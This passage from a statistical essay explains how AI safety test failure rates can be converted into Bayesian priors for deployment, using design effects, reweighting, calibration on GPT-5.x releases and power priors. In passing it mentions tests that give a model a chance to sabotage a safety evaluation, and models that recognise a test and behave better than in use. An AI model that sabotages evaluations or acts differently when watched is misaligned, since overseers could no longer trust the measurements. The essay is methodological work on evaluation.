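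The test's system prompt and safeguards also have to match those in deployment. If a test leaves out the production safeguards, as OpenAI's did for GPT-5.4, an analyst can either count deployed failures before any filter acts or multiply the test failure rate by the share of failures that get past the filters. That share has to be measured on the same kind of failure, because a filter that stops 90% of crude jailbreaks may stop far fewer of the failures that arise in ordinary conversation.

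### Counting independent evidence

Broadwater drew 100 replies to each of 90 prompts, or 9,000 replies per model. Replies to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so this sample is less informative than 9,000 independent replies would be. If a model reliably fails on a prompt, the hundredth failure adds almost no information beyond the first few.

The correction for prompts written from one template also applies to repeated replies to the same prompt. It divides the number of replies by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which statisticians call the *design effect*. Here m is the number of replies per prompt, and the correlation ρ is the share of the total variance in outcomes that lies between prompts. ρ is 0 if all prompts fail equally often, and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 9,000 replies give about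 as much information as 178 independent trials. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the correction to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling and notes that intervals widen by the square root of the design effect, which is about seven here.

Correlation between replies to the same prompt reduces the effective number of failures available for a prior. Gemma gave about 480 harmful replies out of 9,000. If the replies were independent, the failure rate would have a relative uncertainty of about 5%. At ρ = 0.5, the 480 failures are equivalent to 9.5 independent ones, and the relative uncertainty is 32%. Broadwater treats replies as independent and acknowledges that this may understate the uncertainty, but accounts for the correlation when comparing temperatures by resampling whole prompts.

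More replies per prompt won't help much. As m grows, the effective number of trials per prompt approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 the 90 prompts can't provide more than 180 effective trials. A thousand replies to each would raise the total from 178 to just under 180. Spreading the original 9,000 replies over 900 prompts, ten to each, would raise it to 1,636.

The correlation has to be estimated from data, and it varies widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of how often language models name individual people, measured a correlation of 0.258 among 20 answers to the same prompt, which made its 2,400 answers equivalent to 407 independent ones. The correlation can be much higher for repeated grading. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent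 to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Having a grader score the same reply ten times therefore does little to correct its errors.

If an analyst has already fitted a Beta(α, β) distribution to the prompts' failure rates, as Feng and colleagues do, the correlation is 1/(α + β + 1). With α = 0.4 and β = 4, this is 0.19, and Broadwater's sample would count as about 465 trials. But *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that standard errors are too small when there are few clusters, and that pilot studies are usually too small to estimate the correlation well. Trying a range of correlations is safer. For 90 prompts with 100 replies each, a correlation of 0.2 gives 433 trials and one of 0.8 gives 112. The higher value is more plausible at temperature 0, where a model's replies to the same prompt hardly vary.

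This correction is wrong in two cases. The first is when we only want to know how often the model fails on these particular 90 prompts. Differences between prompts are then not a source of error, and extra replies do help. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) work on this question in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, giving each prompt its own Beta distribution and choosing which prompt to run next. A deployment forecast covers untested prompts, so it needs the correction. The second case is when we compare two models on the same prompts. *Who Gets Named* points out that sharing prompts makes such comparisons more precise, so a suite can rank two models reliably while giving only an imprecise estimate of either one's failure rate.

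### Reweighting by type of prompt

Even a well-counted suite estimates the failure rate for its own mix of prompts. Let p(x) be the probability that a real request is x, q(x) the probability that the suite contains it, and h(x) the chance that the model fails on it. The deployment failure rate is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all requests. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) turns this into an average over the suite:

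estimate = (1/n) Σ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

and yᵢ is 1 if the model failed on test prompt i and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this *importance weighting*. A prompt that is ten times as common in the suite as in real traffic counts for a tenth.

Nobody can write down p(x) for every possible request, so in practice analysts sort prompts into types and weight those. The estimate becomes Σ pₖθₖ, where pₖ is the share of traffic that belongs to type k and θₖ is the test failure rate for that type. Suppose a suite consists of equal thirds of ordinary, borderline and adversarial prompts:

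| Prompt type | Share of traffic | Weight | Test failure rate | Failures per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 2.97 | 0.01% | 9.9 |
| Borderline | 1% | 0.03 | 2% | 20 |
| Adversarial | 0.1% | 0.003 | 20% | 20 |

The suite reports the plain average of the three failure rates, 7.3%. The traffic-weighted rate is almost 150 times lower, at about 50 failures per 100,000 turns. Adversarial turns make up 0.1% of traffic but produce 40% of the failures. If their share were 0.3%, with ordinary traffic correspondingly lower, the total would be about 90 per 100,000, so an error of 0.2 percentage points in the traffic mix would nearly double the forecast.

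The shares are therefore worth measuring carefully. Suppose someone labels 2,000 logged conversations and finds two adversarial ones. The 95% interval for the adversarial share runs from 0.012% to 0.36%, which puts the total between 32 and 102 failures per 100,000. Finding 20 in 20,000 would narrow that range to between 42 and 61. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) carries such uncertainty through to the final figure. It considers every prior for the traffic mix with a fixed total weight, s, rather than choosing one. If mₖ of M logged requests belong to type k, the estimated share then lies between mₖ/(M + s) and (mₖ + s)/(M + s). With s = 2, two adversarial requests in 2,000 give a range of 0.1% to 0.2%. This range reflects only the choice of prior and does not include sampling error.

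Without logs, the mix of questions in real traffic is a guess, and the estimated score can depend heavily on it. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If nine tenths of real questions resemble the easier test, the weighted score is 87%, and if nine tenths resemble the harder one, it is 59%. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) uses these scores to argue that a public dataset is only a proxy for real use until someone establishes how the two are related. The mix mattered less for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose estimated reliability stayed fairly stable when Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues varied the proportions of the same two tests.

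The example also shows why splitting tests equally among the three prompt types is a poor design for forecasting. With 1,000 ordinary prompts failing at 0.01%, the suite would usually find no ordinary failures, and a single failure would put their estimated contribution at 99 per 100,000 instead of 10. If every test takes the same effort, the estimate is most precise when the number of tests for each type is proportional to pₖ√(θₖ(1 − θₖ)). In this example, 85% of tests would go to ordinary prompts, 12% to borderline ones and 3% to adversarial ones. With 100,000 tests, the standard error would be 3.7 failures per 100,000, against 7.1 for a plain random sample of traffic. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling, which tests more heavily where failures are likely and then corrects for the bias, for failures too rare for their replay test to find.

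One assumption behind reweighting is that failure rates within a type are the same in the suite and in real traffic. This does not hold when the suite's builders chose prompts because they cause failures, as OpenAI did for its Challenging Prompts. If the model fails on 2% of the suite's borderline prompts but 0.5% of real ones, borderline prompts contribute 5 failures per 100,000 requests rather than 20. The assumption also does not hold when a type is too broad. *More Agents, More Reliable?* recommends defining types by features that predict difficulty, such as the task and the evidence available to the model, so that requests within a type are about equally hard. A developer can test the assumption by replaying a few thousand real requests of one type and comparing the failure rate with the suite's. If all the suite's borderline prompts came from one source, the developer can't tell from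 the suite alone how much the failure rate would differ for prompts from another source.

The other assumption is that the suite covers every type of request in the traffic. Suppose 1% of turns belong to long sessions with tools, which the suite omits, and the model fails on 10% of them. These turns add 100 failures per 100,000 turns and triple the total. Weighting can't account for them because q(x) is zero, so there are no results to weight. The analyst can still estimate the untested share from logs and report it. An untested 1% adds between 0 and 1,000 failures per 100,000. If that range is too wide for the decision, the suite needs new tests that cover those turns.

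### Calibrating against earlier releases

A developer who has released several models can convert test results without estimating the traffic mix. The developer knows how often each earlier model failed on the test suite and in production, and can fit a curve that predicts the production failure rate from the test failure rate.

Williams and colleagues did this for nine categories of harmful content, using GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. With x as a model's failure rate on Challenging Prompts and q as its production rate, they fitted a separate line for each category:

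log q = b log x + c

They smoothed every rate by adding half a failure, so that no logarithm was infinite. A slope b of 1 means that production failures are a constant fraction of suite failures. A slope of 0 means that the suite score is irrelevant and the forecast is simply a typical past rate. They then put GPT-5.4's suite score into each line. These are the results in failures per 100,000 turns, beside what the previous model's rate would have predicted:

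| Category | Forecast from the suite | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 47.6 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 12.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 53.9 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 18.6 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 6.6 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 23.7 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 4.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Help with nonviolent wrongdoing | 0.7 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
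| Extremism | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

Calibration moves the estimates to roughly the right scale. In the seven categories where GPT-5.4 failed at least one of the suite's prompts, the calibrated forecasts are within a factor of about 2.1 of the actual rates. But most of the improvement over the raw suite rates comes from knowing the earlier production rates. Using GPT-5.2's production rates unchanged gives a median error of 1.38-fold, compared with 1.86-fold for the calibrated forecasts, and is more accurate in five of the nine categories.

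Each line has two parameters but only three data points, and refitting the published rates gives slopes that make little sense together. For hate, the slope is about 0.16, so doubling the suite failure rate raises the forecast by only 12%. The forecast of 18.6 therefore barely differs from GPT-5.2's rate, even though the suite rate had risen from 2.1% to 5.7%. The actual rate more than doubled, to 39.0. For sexual content, the slope is about −1, because the earlier models that failed more often on the suite happened to fail less often in production. GPT-5.4's suite rate rose, so the line predicted a fall to 53.9, but the actual rate also rose, to 110.2.

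Three points also give almost no information about how large the error is likely to be. With one degree of freedom left, the standard 95% prediction interval for hate covers nearly every rate from 0 to 100%.

The largest forecast errors occur where the model failed no test prompts. GPT-5.4 failed none of the nonviolent wrongdoing prompts, where the lowest earlier rate had been 7.7%, so the forecast of 0.7 lies far outside the range of the data. The forecast also depends on the smoothing, which treats zero failures as half a failure. Half a failure is a smaller share of a larger suite, so zero failures in a suite ten times as large would have lowered the forecast to about 0.1, even further from the actual 11.4. For extremism, every earlier score was also zero, so the line had no real differences to fit.

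A simpler method is to fix the slope at 1 and apply the last release's ratio. This would have been more accurate than the fitted line for hate (forecast 48, actual 39.0) but less accurate for self-harm (forecast 1.4, actual 3.7). OpenAI uses a cruder version for its gender bias test, dividing the score by 10 because it picked prompts meant to be ten times as difficult as normal traffic. A single factor like this needs checking against production counts, because the measured factors for harmful content vary widely. With so few releases, it makes more sense to treat the ratio as uncertain and share information across categories than to fit nine separate lines.

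### Suites with no usable conversion

For some suites no conversion is possible, and several signs of this are visible before release.

Some test results can't be restated in the deployment unit. Examples are a best-of-392 score without the individual attempts and a red-teaming campaign in which an expert adapted every probe to the last reply. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red-teamers often want to show that a failure is possible and see what it looks like, rather than measure anything. The share of their probes that succeed mostly reflects how hard they tried.

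A second sign is that the analyst can't tell what share of traffic resembles the test prompts. If a test puts the model in an invented company and gives it a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation, the logs may contain nothing similar, and then any weight the analyst assigns is made up. Such a test may still be good evidence about what the model would do if the situation arose, but it doesn't measure how often the situation will arise.

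The suite's history can also rule out the conversion, as it does for OpenAI's extremism prompts, where every result was zero. If past scores and production rates have moved in opposite directions, or the new score lies well outside the earlier range, the fitted line isn't safe to use. The most practical check is to refit the conversion without the latest release, forecast that release's production rate, and see whether the forecast is closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate is. On OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts mostly weren't closer.

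Kaur offers a check that needs no production data, which is to run the same procedure on a reference model known to have the problem and on another known to be acceptable. If the procedure draws failures from the bad model 90% of the time and from the good one 10% of the time, a clean result on a new model is evidence that it is acceptable. If both figures are 90%, the result doesn't help tell which kind the new model is. Kaur adds that a model that recognizes the test may behave better than the reference model did, so even a good result on this check can overstate how well the suite detects the problem.

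When a test suite fails these checks, its failure rate should not be used in the prior. The estimate has to start instead from a replay test, the previous model's production rate or expert judgment. The individual failures are still useful for fixing the model and deciding what to monitor after release.

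## Discounting test data with a power prior

Once an analyst has converted test results to the scale of real traffic, the next decision is how much weight they deserve. Medical statisticians face the same decision when an earlier trial may or may not resemble the current one. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed the power prior for this purpose:

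prior(θ) ∝ L(θ | test data)^a0 × initial prior(θ)

Here θ is the deployment failure rate and a0 is the *discount exponent*, a number between 0 and 1. At a0 = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and a test trial counts as much as a turn of real use. At a0 = 0 only the initial prior is left.

The formula becomes simple arithmetic for failure counts. With y0 failures in N0 independent trials, raising the likelihood to the power a0 multiplies both the failures and the passes by a0. Starting from a Beta(a, b) initial prior, the result is

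Beta(a + a0 y0, b + a0 (N0 − y0))

with an effective sample size of a + b + a0 N0, as Bennett, White and colleagues (2021), in *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data*, point out. The Poisson likelihood is proportional to θ^y0 e^(−N0 θ), so a Gamma(a, b) initial prior becomes

Gamma(a + a0 y0, b + a0 N0)

For the initial prior, *Jeffreys* again means half a failure, now with almost no exposure. (*Early termination in single-parameter model phase II clinical trial designs* writes it as Gamma(0.5, 0.001).)

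In either form, the exponent multiplies both the number of failures and the exposure. With an exponent of 0.1, 40 failures in 200,000 turns count as 4 failures in 20,000. Dividing both counts by the design effect to correct for correlated replies is equivalent to using an exponent of one over the design effect. An analyst may need both adjustments, because the correction accounts for repetition within the test and the exponent discussed here accounts for the difference between the test and real use.

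### Wider, but in the same place

Since failures and exposure shrink together, discounting can't correct a rate that is in the wrong place. Take GPT-5.4's rates for hateful content, 5.7% on OpenAI's adversarial suite and about 0.04% in production, and suppose the suite's result was 57 failures in 1,000 prompts. Starting from the Jeffreys prior, three choices of exponent give these priors:

| Exponent | Prior | Mean | 95% interval |
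|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(57.5, 943.5) | 5.7% | 4.4% to 7.3% |
| 0.1 | Beta(6.2, 94.8) | 6.1% | 2.4% to 11.6% |
| 0.01 | Beta(1.07, 9.93) | 9.7% | 0.3% to 32% |

Discounting the test data to 1% of its weight makes the interval very wide, but its lower end is still more than eight times the real rate. The prior assigns a probability of only about 1 in 400 to a rate as low as the real one.

The mean even moves the wrong way, from 5.7% to nearly 10%, because discounting the test data gives more influence to the initial prior, and the Jeffreys prior has a mean of 50%. With a flat initial prior, the peak would stay at 5.7% whatever the exponent. In Ibrahim and Chen's simulated regression, smaller exponents likewise flattened the curves but barely moved their peaks.

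The prompts therefore have to be converted to ordinary turns before they are discounted. At GPT-5.2's ratio of about 120, the 1,000 prompts count as 120,000 ordinary turns, which gives Gamma(0.5 + 57 a0, 120,000 a0). At full weight (a0 = 1), this prior has a mean of 48 failures per 100,000 turns and a 95% interval of 36 to 61.

The actual rate of 39 happens to fall inside the interval, but an analyst could not have justified such a narrow one beforehand. The ratio for hate had fallen from about 420 to 120 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so a converted test rate can still be off by a factor of three or four. The discount exponent is meant to allow for this error.

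### Reznik's formula for the exponent

For most of the method's history, analysts have picked the exponent by judgment or tried several. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived a formula for it:

a0 = d / (2 N0 D + d)

N0 is the number of test trials, and d is the number of unknown parameters, which is 1 for a single failure rate. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the test and deployment distributions, which measures how different they are. It is the average, over test outcomes, of the natural log of the ratio of each outcome's probability at the test failure rate to its probability at the deployment failure rate, and is measured in nats. D is zero if the two rates are equal and grows as they separate.

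The exponent is optimal for one particular goal, which is to predict the deployment data well. Reznik scores a prior by its log-loss, the extra nats paid for forecasting those data from the prior instead of from the true rate. A loss of 1 nat means that the forecast gave the data a probability about 2.7 times too low. For large samples, the part of the expected loss that depends on the exponent is

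−(d/2) ln a0 + a0 (N0 D + d/2)

The first term falls as the exponent rises, because a more concentrated prior leaves less to learn from deployment. The second term, which rises with the exponent, combines the penalties for concentrating the prior around the wrong rate (N0 D) and for random error in the test results (d/2). Setting the derivative to zero gives N0 D + d/2 = d/(2 a0), which rearranges to the formula.

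The formula is easier to interpret in terms of the borrowed sample size, E = a0 N0:

1/E = 1/N0 + 2D/d

E can never exceed N0, and running more tests cannot raise it above d/(2D). If the test rate is 30% and the real rate is 50%, D is 0.082, and even a million test trials count as about six real observations. If D is zero, the formula gives an exponent of 1, and the analyst should pool the data in full.

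Reznik checked the formula against exact calculations for pass-or-fail data, predicting 4,096 new observations in each of six cases. The formula's exponent was slightly too high in all six, by at most 12%. With rates of 30% and 50% and 1,000 earlier trials, the formula gave an exponent of 0.0060, and the exact optimum was 0.0054. In that case, giving the earlier trials full weight lost 67.4 nats, compared with 3.2 for the best exponent. In a separate calculation where both rates were 40%, the best exponent was exactly 1.

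Discounting all the test data works better than keeping a random subset at full weight, by up to half a nat for a single rate, because the discarded trials would have helped to locate the prior. This doesn't apply to an analyst who keeps only the most realistic prompts, because that also changes D. The exponent should stay constant after release. The tests' share of the posterior already falls as E/(E + t) after t real observations, so reducing the exponent too would discount the tests twice.

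That second result assumes a fixed deployment failure rate. If the rate drifts, as OpenAI's rates often did within a single model's deployment, older deployment counts also need discounting.

### What the formula implies for rare failures

Reznik's examples use rates between 20% and 50%. Models usually fail far less often, and the formula is simpler at such low rates. The derivation below applies Reznik's theorem to Poisson counts; Reznik does not state the result.

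Let λ0 be the test failure rate and r the rate ratio, so that the deployment failure rate is rλ0. For Poisson counts, the divergence per unit of exposure is

D = λ0 ln(λ0 / rλ0) − λ0 + rλ0 = λ0 (r − 1 − ln r)

With d = 1, the borrowed exposure is at most 1/(2D). Multiplying that by λ0 gives the number of test failures it contains, and λ0 cancels:

maximum effective failure count = 1 / (2(r − 1 − ln r))

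The cap depends only on the rate ratio r. The best effective failure count A satisfies 1/A = 1/y0 + 2(r − 1 − ln r), where y0 is the number of test failures (strictly, the expected number). The exponent is A/y0.

| Rate ratio r | Cap, in failures | Exponent for 30 test failures | Exponent for 300 test failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.079 | 0.0086 |
| 1.2 | 28 | 0.49 | 0.086 |
| 1.5 | 5.3 | 0.15 | 0.017 |
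| 2 | 1.6 | 0.052 | 0.0054 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.018 | 0.0018 |

If the deployment failure rate is twice the test failure rate, the tests count as at most 1.6 failures, whether they found 30 or 30,000. Running ten times as many tests lowers the exponent by nearly a factor of ten.

The caps are lower when tests understate the real rate than when they overstate it by the same factor, because on a log scale a Gamma distribution falls off faster above its peak than below it. For ratios r near 1, the cap is roughly 1/(ln r)². For an unconverted adversarial suite with a ratio of 1/146, as for GPT-5.4 and hate, the cap is about a tenth of a failure, which in effect discards the raw suite rate.

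An analyst who knew r would multiply the test rate by it and would not need to discount. In practice, the analyst knows roughly how far earlier forecasts missed, but not the size or direction of the next miss. Because the expected loss is linear in D, the analyst can replace the single value of r − 1 − ln r in the formula with its average over the plausible ratios.

That average is sensitive to large misses. In Williams and colleagues' GPT-5.4 replay forecasts, the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking adds 16.7 to a sum over 20 categories, which raises the average to at least 0.83 and lowers the cap to 0.6 failures. Without that category, the published rates give a cap of between two and three failures. Both caps are somewhat too low, because part of the spread is sampling noise in the rarer categories. The chance of another miss that large matters more here than the number of conversations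 replayed. The developer has since fixed the suspected software fault, but a robust mixture prior handles a mix of small errors and occasional huge ones better than a single exponent does.

For the hate category, the 57 converted failures and an assumed remaining ratio of 1.5 give an effective failure count of 4.8 and an exponent of 0.085. The prior is then Gamma(5.3, 10,200), with a mean of 52 per 100,000 and a 95% interval of 18 to 105. With a ratio of 3, which is closer to what happened between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the effective count falls to 0.55 and the interval runs from 3 to about 330. That interval may be too wide to help decide on a release, but it reflects the uncertainty in a conversion that was recently off by more than a factor of three.

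### Where the approximation weakens

Reznik's general theorem assumes that the borrowed sample is large and that the deployment data are much larger. When failures are rare, thousands of borrowed trials may contain only one or two, and these carry nearly all the information. The large-sample argument is therefore weak for the smallest caps in the table.

It is possible to check the extreme case directly. If the tests and the deployment are both very long, and the initial prior is half a failure, the expected log-loss is smallest where

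r − 1 − ln r = 1/(2A) + ln A − ψ(A + ½)

and ψ is the derivative of the log of the gamma function. Solving this for ratios of 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 3 gives 2.5, 5.2, 1.5 and 0.5 failures, close to the caps above. So the small caps themselves are not the main problem.

The initial prior matters more when the test data are heavily discounted. The half a failure it adds is negligible next to 57 failures, but it is almost as large as the 0.55 that remain at a ratio of 3, and it nearly doubles the prior mean. An analyst who discounts this heavily should report how much the initial prior contributes and repeat the analysis with a different one.

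The formula uses the expected number of test failures, but an analyst has only the observed number. A test expected to produce three failures could easily produce one or six, and the exponent doesn't correct the rate for that chance variation. With no failures, y0/N0 is zero at every exponent and the initial prior determines the power prior's center, so that case needs its own methods.

A short deployment may bring few failures, no more than the prior borrowed, which violates the theorem's assumption about deployment data. Reznik's exact treatment of pass-or-fail data covers any ratio of borrowed to new observations. Its optimum hardly changes as observations arrive, but only if the two rates are fairly close. For a week of deployment and a ratio of 3, the table is a guide to the order of magnitude.

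### Letting the data set the exponent

An analyst who doesn't want to choose an exponent can treat it as another unknown, give it a prior distribution, and update that distribution along with the failure rate. Ibrahim and Chen suggested this in their original paper, usually with a Beta distribution.

Their version has a flaw, which *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2022) explains. Statisticians normally drop constants from a likelihood because the constants cancel. When the exponent a0 is unknown, a constant k becomes k^a0, which no longer cancels. For 57 failures in 1,000 trials, the likelihood of the total count includes the number of ways to arrange the failures, about 10^94, and the likelihood of the individual outcomes does not. Both likelihoods describe the same evidence, but using the first instead of the second multiplies the weight on a0 = 1 relative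 to a0 = 0 by about 10^94.

The flaw may explain some early results. Ibrahim and Chen used an AIDS trial with 823 patients to inform the analysis of another with 183. They gave the exponent a distribution centered on 0.5, and its posterior mean was 0.02. When they concentrated the distribution near 0.99, the posterior mean was 0.53.

The *normalized power prior* removes the problem by dividing by the constant that makes the prior for θ integrate to 1 at each value of a0:

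prior(θ, a0) = [L(θ | test data)^a0 × initial prior(θ) / C(a0)] × p(a0)

where C(a0) is the integral of L^a0 times the initial prior, and p(a0) is the exponent's own distribution. Any constant in the likelihood now cancels. For pass-or-fail data, with y failures in n deployed turns, Ye and colleagues give the exponent's posterior as proportional to

p(a0) × B(a + a0 y0 + y, b + a0 (N0 − y0) + n − y) / B(a + a0 y0, b + a0 (N0 − y0))

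where B is the beta function. The ratio measures how well the discounted test data would have predicted the deployed counts. If discounting less would have predicted them better, the distribution shifts toward 1.

*Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2023) shows how little the exponent's distribution can change, even when the old and new data agree perfectly. If the exponent starts with a Beta(p, q) distribution, no amount of new data takes it beyond about Beta(p + ½, q). If it starts with a uniform distribution, its mean rises from 0.5 to at most 0.6. In the paper's real example, two trials of the same antibiotic had success rates of 70.9% and 71.5%, and the exponent's distribution hardly moved.

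They explain this by noting that the exponent describes how much data sets differ, so two data sets provide only one comparison, however many patients are in each. *The relationship between the power prior and hierarchical models* (Chen and Ibrahim, 2006) had already connected the exponent to the between-study variance in a hierarchical model, which is just as hard to estimate from two studies.

Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) proved in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* that any fixed difference between the two data sets eventually drives the exponent to zero as both grow in proportion. They also proved, for a broad class of regression models, that the exponent does not settle at one when the data agree. The move toward zero can be slow. In an example from Pawel and colleagues, the old estimate is three standard errors away from a new estimate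 that has no error, yet the exponent's distribution is only slightly peaked, at around 0.1.

Ye and colleagues prove a more favorable result. With a uniform starting distribution, the most probable value of the exponent is 1 when the data sets agree, and can be 1 when they differ slightly. This is compatible with the other proofs because a distribution can peak at 1 and still have most of its weight spread over lower values.

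Reznik's formula helps identify which of these results are faults. With any fixed difference, the best exponent also falls toward zero as the test grows, because the amount worth borrowing stays constant, so a shrinking exponent is correct in itself. An exponent that stays below 1 when the data agree is a real fault, but for a single rate a fixed exponent of 0.6 loses only 0.055 nats compared with full pooling, which is hardly a reason to avoid the method.

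The stronger objection for a release decision is that there are no deployed turns before launch. With y and n both zero, the two beta functions in the formula above are equal, and the exponent's posterior is the same as its prior, p(a0). The test data alone can't be used to estimate how relevant they are to deployment. The exponent, or its distribution, has to be based on the errors of earlier forecasts or, where there are none, on expert judgment.

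A uniform distribution for the exponent is still a strong assumption. With 57 test failures, it puts a 91% probability on the tests counting for more than five failures, which is roughly the cap for a rate ratio of 1.5. More careful choices also need outside judgment. Shen and colleagues pick the Beta distribution that best encourages borrowing when the data agree and limits it when they differ by a *maximum tolerable difference*, which the analyst must specify.

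Methods that set the exponent from the observed agreement between old and new data become useful once there are some counts from deployment. Bennett and colleagues designed theirs for trials with an interim analysis. Their exponent is the probability that the old and current rates are equivalent, within bounds chosen in advance. If the rates look alike, the trial then recruits fewer control patients. In a staged rollout, a developer could similarly compare test results with the first few thousand users' conversations before expanding access. The comparison would come too late to inform the decision to admit those first users.

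### Separate exponents for several test sets

Developers usually have more than one kind of test, and some deserve more trust than others. Ibrahim and Chen allow a separate exponent for each data set, and the likelihoods multiply. In the Gamma form this means adding up the discounted counts:

Gamma(a + Σ a0k yk, b + Σ a0k Nk)

where test k found yk failures in Nk units of exposure. Alt, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *hdbayes*, provide software for the general regression case, but counts need only a spreadsheet.

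The replay forecast for GPT-5.4 was 25 hateful replies per 100,000. Suppose this came from 25 flags in 100,000 turns, and that the analyst expects replay to be off by a factor of 1.5 and the converted adversarial suite by a factor of 3. The formula then gives replay an exponent of 0.17 and the suite an exponent of 0.0096. Together they contribute 4.9 failures over 18,600 turns, nearly all of the weight coming from replay. Adding the initial half-failure gives a prior mean of 29 per 100,000, with an interval of 10 to 58. The suite's results must be converted to the deployment scale before they enter the sum, because the unconverted 57 failures in 1,000 prompts would add failures but almost no exposure.

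Adding the counts assumes that the tests err independently. This is often untrue, because two suites may share a grader, a source of prompts or a sampling pipeline that differs from production. If the analyst splits the 57-failure suite at random into two halves and applies a ratio of 1.5 to each separately, each half is worth about 4.5 failures, and the total is 8.9 instead of 4.8. The apparent evidence almost doubles without any new data. Tests likely to miss in the same direction for the same reason should share one cap.

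Some versions link the exponents. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes one, by Banbeta and colleagues, that draws them from a common distribution, so that evidence about one data set's relevance informs the exponents of the others. This makes the exponents similar, but the model still treats the data sets' errors as independent, so the double counting persists. The method also needs current data to learn from. In *From priors to performance*, Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026) review it alongside the alternatives and note that it requires extra computation. Each data set with an unknown exponent needs its own normalizing constant, which software usually has to estimate numerically, but the constants don't matter when the exponents are fixed.

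Ye and colleagues suggest dividing data from a long period into shorter, more uniform sets. For replay tests, this would let recent conversations count for more than old ones, provided the analyst lowers each exponent enough to stay within the shared cap.

### Is a fixed exponent arbitrary?

*Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* calls the difficulty of choosing a0 the major criticism of the power prior, and Bennett and colleagues agree that it is hard to choose a fixed value before seeing current data. This criticism matters in safety work because a developer who wants to release a model could choose whichever a0 gives the most favorable interval.

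Reznik replies that the choice doesn't have to be exact. Using c times the best exponent costs (d/2)(c − 1 − ln c) nats, which for a single rate works out as follows:

| Exponent used, relative to the best | Extra loss, in nats | Factor by which the forecast's probability falls |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| Half | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Double | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Ten times | 3.35 | 28 |

An error of a factor of two hardly matters. The table supports Reznik's stronger claim, that an order-of-magnitude estimate of D is enough, only for overestimates. Overstating D tenfold makes the exponent up to ten times too low and loses less than a nat, while understating it tenfold can lose more than three nats. An analyst unsure between two exponents should therefore usually take the lower one.

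Log-loss is also only one way to score a prior. Reznik notes that other goals, such as minimizing squared error, involve a similar trade-off with a different constant. A developer who considers underestimating a failure far worse than overestimating it might reasonably choose yet another scoring method.

Ibrahim and Chen recommend trying several values of the exponent, as do the makers of *hdbayes*. In the converted hate example, the exponent of 0.085 gave an upper limit of 105 failures per 100,000. Halving the exponent raises that limit to 139 and doubling it lowers the limit to 85, while the mean stays between 50 and 57. If the developer would hold back the model only at rates above 200, all three exponents lead to the same decision. With a threshold of 100, the decision depends on the exponent, and more prompts from the same suite would barely help because the cap already limits how much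 information they can add. The developer would learn more by checking the conversion ratio against another past release.

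## Modelling the ratio between test and deployment rates

A power prior widens the distribution around the test failure rate but leaves its center where it was. If earlier tests of the same kind mostly came out too low, an analyst would want to raise the new estimate as well as widen it. Modelling the rate ratio directly does both:

log(deployment failure rate) = log(test failure rate) + δ, where δ ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

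The difference δ is the natural log of the rate ratio. Its mean is μ, so e^μ is the typical rate ratio. Its standard deviation σ, the *spread*, measures how much δ varies from case to case. With a spread of 0.6, about two thirds of rate ratios fall within a factor of 1.8 of the typical one. The model amounts to the calibration line from earlier releases with its slope fixed at 1 and an explicit estimate of its likely error.

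### Bias allowance in medicine

Medical statisticians call this a *bias-allowance model*. They use it when the evidence on a treatment comes from flawed studies, or from patients unlike the ones they care about. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes an early version by Spiegelhalter and Best, who gave each study a quality weight based only on its design: 1 for a randomized trial, 0.5 for a registry study and 0.2 for a case series. These weights only reduce a study's influence, on the assumption that the biases average out to zero.

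*Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) gives each bias a mean as well as a variance. Internal bias occurs when a study fails to measure what it was designed to measure, and external bias occurs when it was designed to measure something other than what the decision needs. In AI testing, a grader that overlooks failures would cause internal bias, and unrealistic prompts would cause external bias. For each source of bias, an assessor marks a range that is twice as likely to contain the bias's true effect as to miss it. On the log scale, the midpoint of this range is the mean and half its width is roughly the standard deviation. If the sources are independent, their means and variances both add.

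An analyst could describe a replay test in the same way. Two-to-one odds that the rate ratio is between 0.8 and 2.2 correspond to a mean difference of 0.28 in the natural log of the rates and a spread of 0.51, which makes the typical ratio 1.33.

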